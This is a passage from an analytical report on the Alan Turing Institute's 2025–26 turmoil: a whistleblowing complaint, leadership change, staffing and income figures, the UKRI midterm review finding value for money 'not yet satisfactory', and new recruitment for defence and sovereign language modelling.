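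Much of this was a change of emphasis, because the institute's 2023 strategy had already given the defence of critical infrastructure as an example of a mission, two years before Kyle's letter. The letter had its larger effect in 2026, when the institute's funder adopted a similar priority.

### The complaint and the change of chief executive

In August 2025 staff sent a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the institute's leaders of misusing public money, presiding over a toxic culture and failing to deliver the charity's mission, the BBC reported. They also feared that the institute would collapse if the government withdrew its funding.

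The Commission responded in 2026 with guidance to the trustees. Guidance is milder than an official warning or a statutory inquiry (the Commission's formal investigation), and it does not establish whether the allegations were true.

Innes resigned on 27 August 2025, according to the annual report, and the institute announced her departure in September. Times Higher Education reported that she would stay until the transformation programme ended later that year, and she was still working her notice when the trustees approved the accounts in December. The timing suggests that the complaint or the letter may have played a part, but the institute presented her departure as the end of a period of reform. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September, and the institute kept its new direction after both he and Innes had left.

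### The case for rebuilding the institute

The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, argued in July 2025 that closing projects was not enough. It wanted the institute rebuilt from the ground up and the whole board of trustees replaced. According to UKTN's summary, it argued that the institute had fallen behind the global frontier of AI research, had worked on too many subjects, from health to ethics, and had ignored defence and national security.

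The claim about defence is wrong, at least as UKTN reports it. The institute does its defence and security work through a subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited, which had an income of £14.4 million in 2024–25, 29% of the institute's total.

The argument about frontier AI is stronger, because an institute that wants to train large models has to recruit and pay specialists, provide them with computing power, and have leaders who can judge their work. A board that had overseen the scattered portfolio might also struggle to build something very different.

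Replacing the whole board would have had drawbacks, because the institute was already in the middle of a restructure and new trustees would have needed time to learn about its contracts and finances. Three new trustees had joined between November 2024 and June 2025, but founding universities had nominated two of them, so this was far from the influx of people from AI, defence and startups that the think tank wanted.

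### Staff numbers before the second round

The most recent accounts run to March 2025. They cover the consultation and most of the project decisions, but not the second round of job cuts or the departure of the Public Policy Programme's directors. The 2025–26 accounts are not due at the Charity Commission until the end of January 2027, so the size of the workforce after the cuts is unknown.

The accounts do show how the workforce changed during the first round:

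| Average number of employees | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and innovation | 117 | 144 |
| Support for science and innovation | 205 | 175 |
| Operational teams | 102 | 98 |
| Partnership development | 11 | 10 |
| Executive leadership | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **438** | **433** |

On these figures, the institute had almost a quarter more scientists in the year of the consultation than in the year before. It was starting new missions, so some of the increase may be real. But the number of scientists rose by 27 while the number of support staff fell by 30, which suggests that the institute may have reclassified some support staff as scientists.

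The first round did not reduce staff costs either. They rose from £29.1 million to £31.5 million, or from about £66,500 to £72,700 per employee. Most of the increase was in wages and salaries. Spending on contractors doubled to £0.7 million, but spending on secondments fell by more than that increase, so the rise does not mean that temporary staff were replacing permanent ones overall. Termination payments were too small to affect the total much.

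Research at universities did not shrink that year. The institute's grants to partner institutions rose from £13.7 million to £14.6 million.

An institute's capacity also includes the working relationships its researchers build, which headcount doesn't measure. The Alan Turing Institute wrote in its 2023–24 annual report that the AI Standards Hub had 1,500 registered members and a forum for more than 30 regulators after its first year. When the person who led the work leaves, as Florian Ostmann did, an institute can keep the website and the members' list, but a successor has to earn the regulators' trust again.

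### More income, mostly from government

The institute's income was £49.0 million in 2024–25 and its spending was £58.1 million, leaving a deficit of £9.2 million after rounding. Both income and spending were higher than the year before. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows how the sources of income had changed:

| Financial year | Total income | Spending | Income from government contracts |
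|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £37.3m | £31.7m | £2.9m |
| 2021–22 | £51.1m | £39.3m | £2.7m |
| 2022–23 | £52.5m | £47.3m | £5.6m |
| 2023–24 | £45.0m | £53.0m | £9.0m |
| 2024–25 | £49.0m | £58.1m | £12.9m |

The institute later corrected its 2023–24 income to £44.2 million.

Income from government contracts more than doubled in the two years before Kyle's letter, and much of it probably came from defence and security work. So the institute was already moving towards defence financially before he asked it to.

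Income looks worse without the core grant and government contracts. The rest fell from about £20.2 million to £18.2 million, counting both of EPSRC's 2023–24 awards as core funding. Income from the Lloyd's Register Foundation fell from £571,000 in 2023–24 to £42,000 the next year. The foundation was still one of the institute's nine strategic partners, and grant income often arrives unevenly, so the drop does not mean that it had lost confidence in the institute.

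Contracts can only partly replace grants. The defence subsidiary spent £14.1 million of its £14.4 million income, leaving a surplus of £0.3 million, down from about £1 million. Its contracts pay for defence researchers and their work but leave very little for anything else.

The institute's total funds also fell, from £46.3 million in April 2023 to £28.3 million in March 2025, leaving much less money put aside for research. But its free reserves, which it holds for emergencies, rose from £9 million to £11.1 million in the year to March 2025, above the trustees' new minimum of £9.2 million.

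### Why closing projects saved little at first

The institute expected savings from about October 2025, but warned that a fall in project grants would offset them in the short term.

Suppose a project costs £500,000 a year, including an £80,000 share of rent, payroll and other common costs, and an outside grant covers £450,000. The institute appears to be subsidising it by £50,000. But if the project closes, the institute loses the £450,000 grant and saves only £420,000, because it still has to pay the common costs. That leaves it £30,000 worse off. To benefit, it has to cut the common costs too or bring in a new project that helps pay for them.

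This is probably why the institute restructured its operational teams after the review of projects. With fewer projects to support, it could try to reduce the shared costs that remained after the closures. New missions could also attract grants to replace those lost, but writing and assessing proposals takes time.

In its accounts, the institute forecast that from 2026–27 it would return to surplus and its portfolio would consist entirely of Turing 2.0 missions. If it met that target at the end of the year, more than two years would have passed since the consultation began. The accounts do not state the size of the expected surplus or how much grant income the institute expected to lose.

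### The midterm review

UKRI published the findings of its midterm review over the Easter weekend in April 2026, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. The review found strong foundations and clear evidence of scientific excellence. But it concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's summary, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*.

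The panel made five main recommendations:

- a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence;
- stronger and more open governance and ways of setting priorities;
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny;
- better engagement with important stakeholders, including places for them on the board;
- a framework for measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

This was a poor result for an institute that had spent 18 months cutting projects to become more focused. The 2024 panel had also complained about governance and an unclear purpose, so the closures had evidently solved neither problem.

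The comparison is a little unfair because the goal had changed. The 2024 panel supported three grand challenges and asked how the institute would deliver them. The 2026 panel wanted one purpose, with defence and security at its core, which was close to what Kyle had asked for. Even if the institute had carried out Turing 2.0 perfectly, it would not have matched the new recommendation. Some of the savings also had only a few months to appear.

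The recommendation to reinstate scientific advice is more damaging to the project review, because it implies that the institute once had outside scientists scrutinise its work and then stopped. If it stopped before the autumn of 2024, management judged more than 100 projects without them. The institute did get outside advice on Digital Society and Policy, but a single programme review is a poor substitute for regular scrutiny of the whole portfolio.

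UKRI asked for a plan and a set of "critical success factors" by September 2026, and an independent assessor would then review them. It also said it would work with the incoming chief executive.

### The "positive progress" of November 2026

On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported a more favourable verdict, that the institute was making "positive progress" towards better value for money and was on the right trajectory after a turbulent period.

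It is unclear whether this was a new assessment or a fuller publication of the April review. The timing suggests it was new, since UKRI had promised an independent assessment after September. But Times Higher Education attributed the finding to "a midterm review", which is what UKRI called the April exercise. The two verdicts could come from the same document, because an institute can make progress on value for money and still fall short of a satisfactory level.

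If the finding dates from the April review, it cannot show that anything improved afterwards. If it is new, it suggests that UKRI's assessors were more satisfied than they had been in the spring. But UKRI had intended to assess a plan, which is easier to produce than results. In either case, the finding would not show that closing the 78 projects had made the institute's research better value.

### Hiring again

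By October 2026 the institute had a new chief executive, George Williamson, and was recruiting senior people. Williamson argued that the UK needed its own AI to avoid depending on foreign systems that others could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*).

The institute had advertised for a chief technology officer in September. The previous one had left in May 2025 after seven months, so the post may have been empty for more than a year. The advert, *Chief Technology Officer*, described the job as "a build-and-lead role, not a caretaking role". The person appointed would build an engineering organisation and the systems for training, testing and deploying AI models. The institute aimed the advert at people from leading AI companies and described its mission as securing "the UK's national resilience for the age of AI". This mission is very close to the first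 recommendation of the midterm review.

The Alan Turing Institute then advertised two "distinguished scientist" posts on 23 October, each with a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. One was for the existing mission on simulating physical systems. The other, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, was to lead a team developing language models, from preparing the data to running finished models on small devices.

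The institute already had some experience of building language models. In spring 2025 the government commissioned a six-week project in which the institute's researchers built one small enough to run on a laptop. The institute said the model answered questions about health symptoms roughly as well as the best large models of the time. Developing models for many uses is much harder, and the institute expected the new scientist to help find the money, data and computing power. The scientist's salary is also well below what leading AI companies pay senior researchers.

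In late October, the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* listed nine vacancies, including posts for engineers in a new defence team that would turn research into tools for analysts. Another was for a fixed-term researcher on trustworthy AI in financial services, in a directorate called "Legacy Projects". So the institute was still hiring for some of its older work two years after it began the review.

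The institute's adverts for scientists listed environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research as research areas, but not health, which had been one of the three grand challenges. The heart research may have continued under another heading, but the omission suggests that the institute was giving health less priority and defence more.

Job adverts show what the institute wanted to build, but it may not fill the posts. Applications for the two distinguished scientist jobs closed in late November 2026, so those scientists are unlikely to have started by the end of the month.
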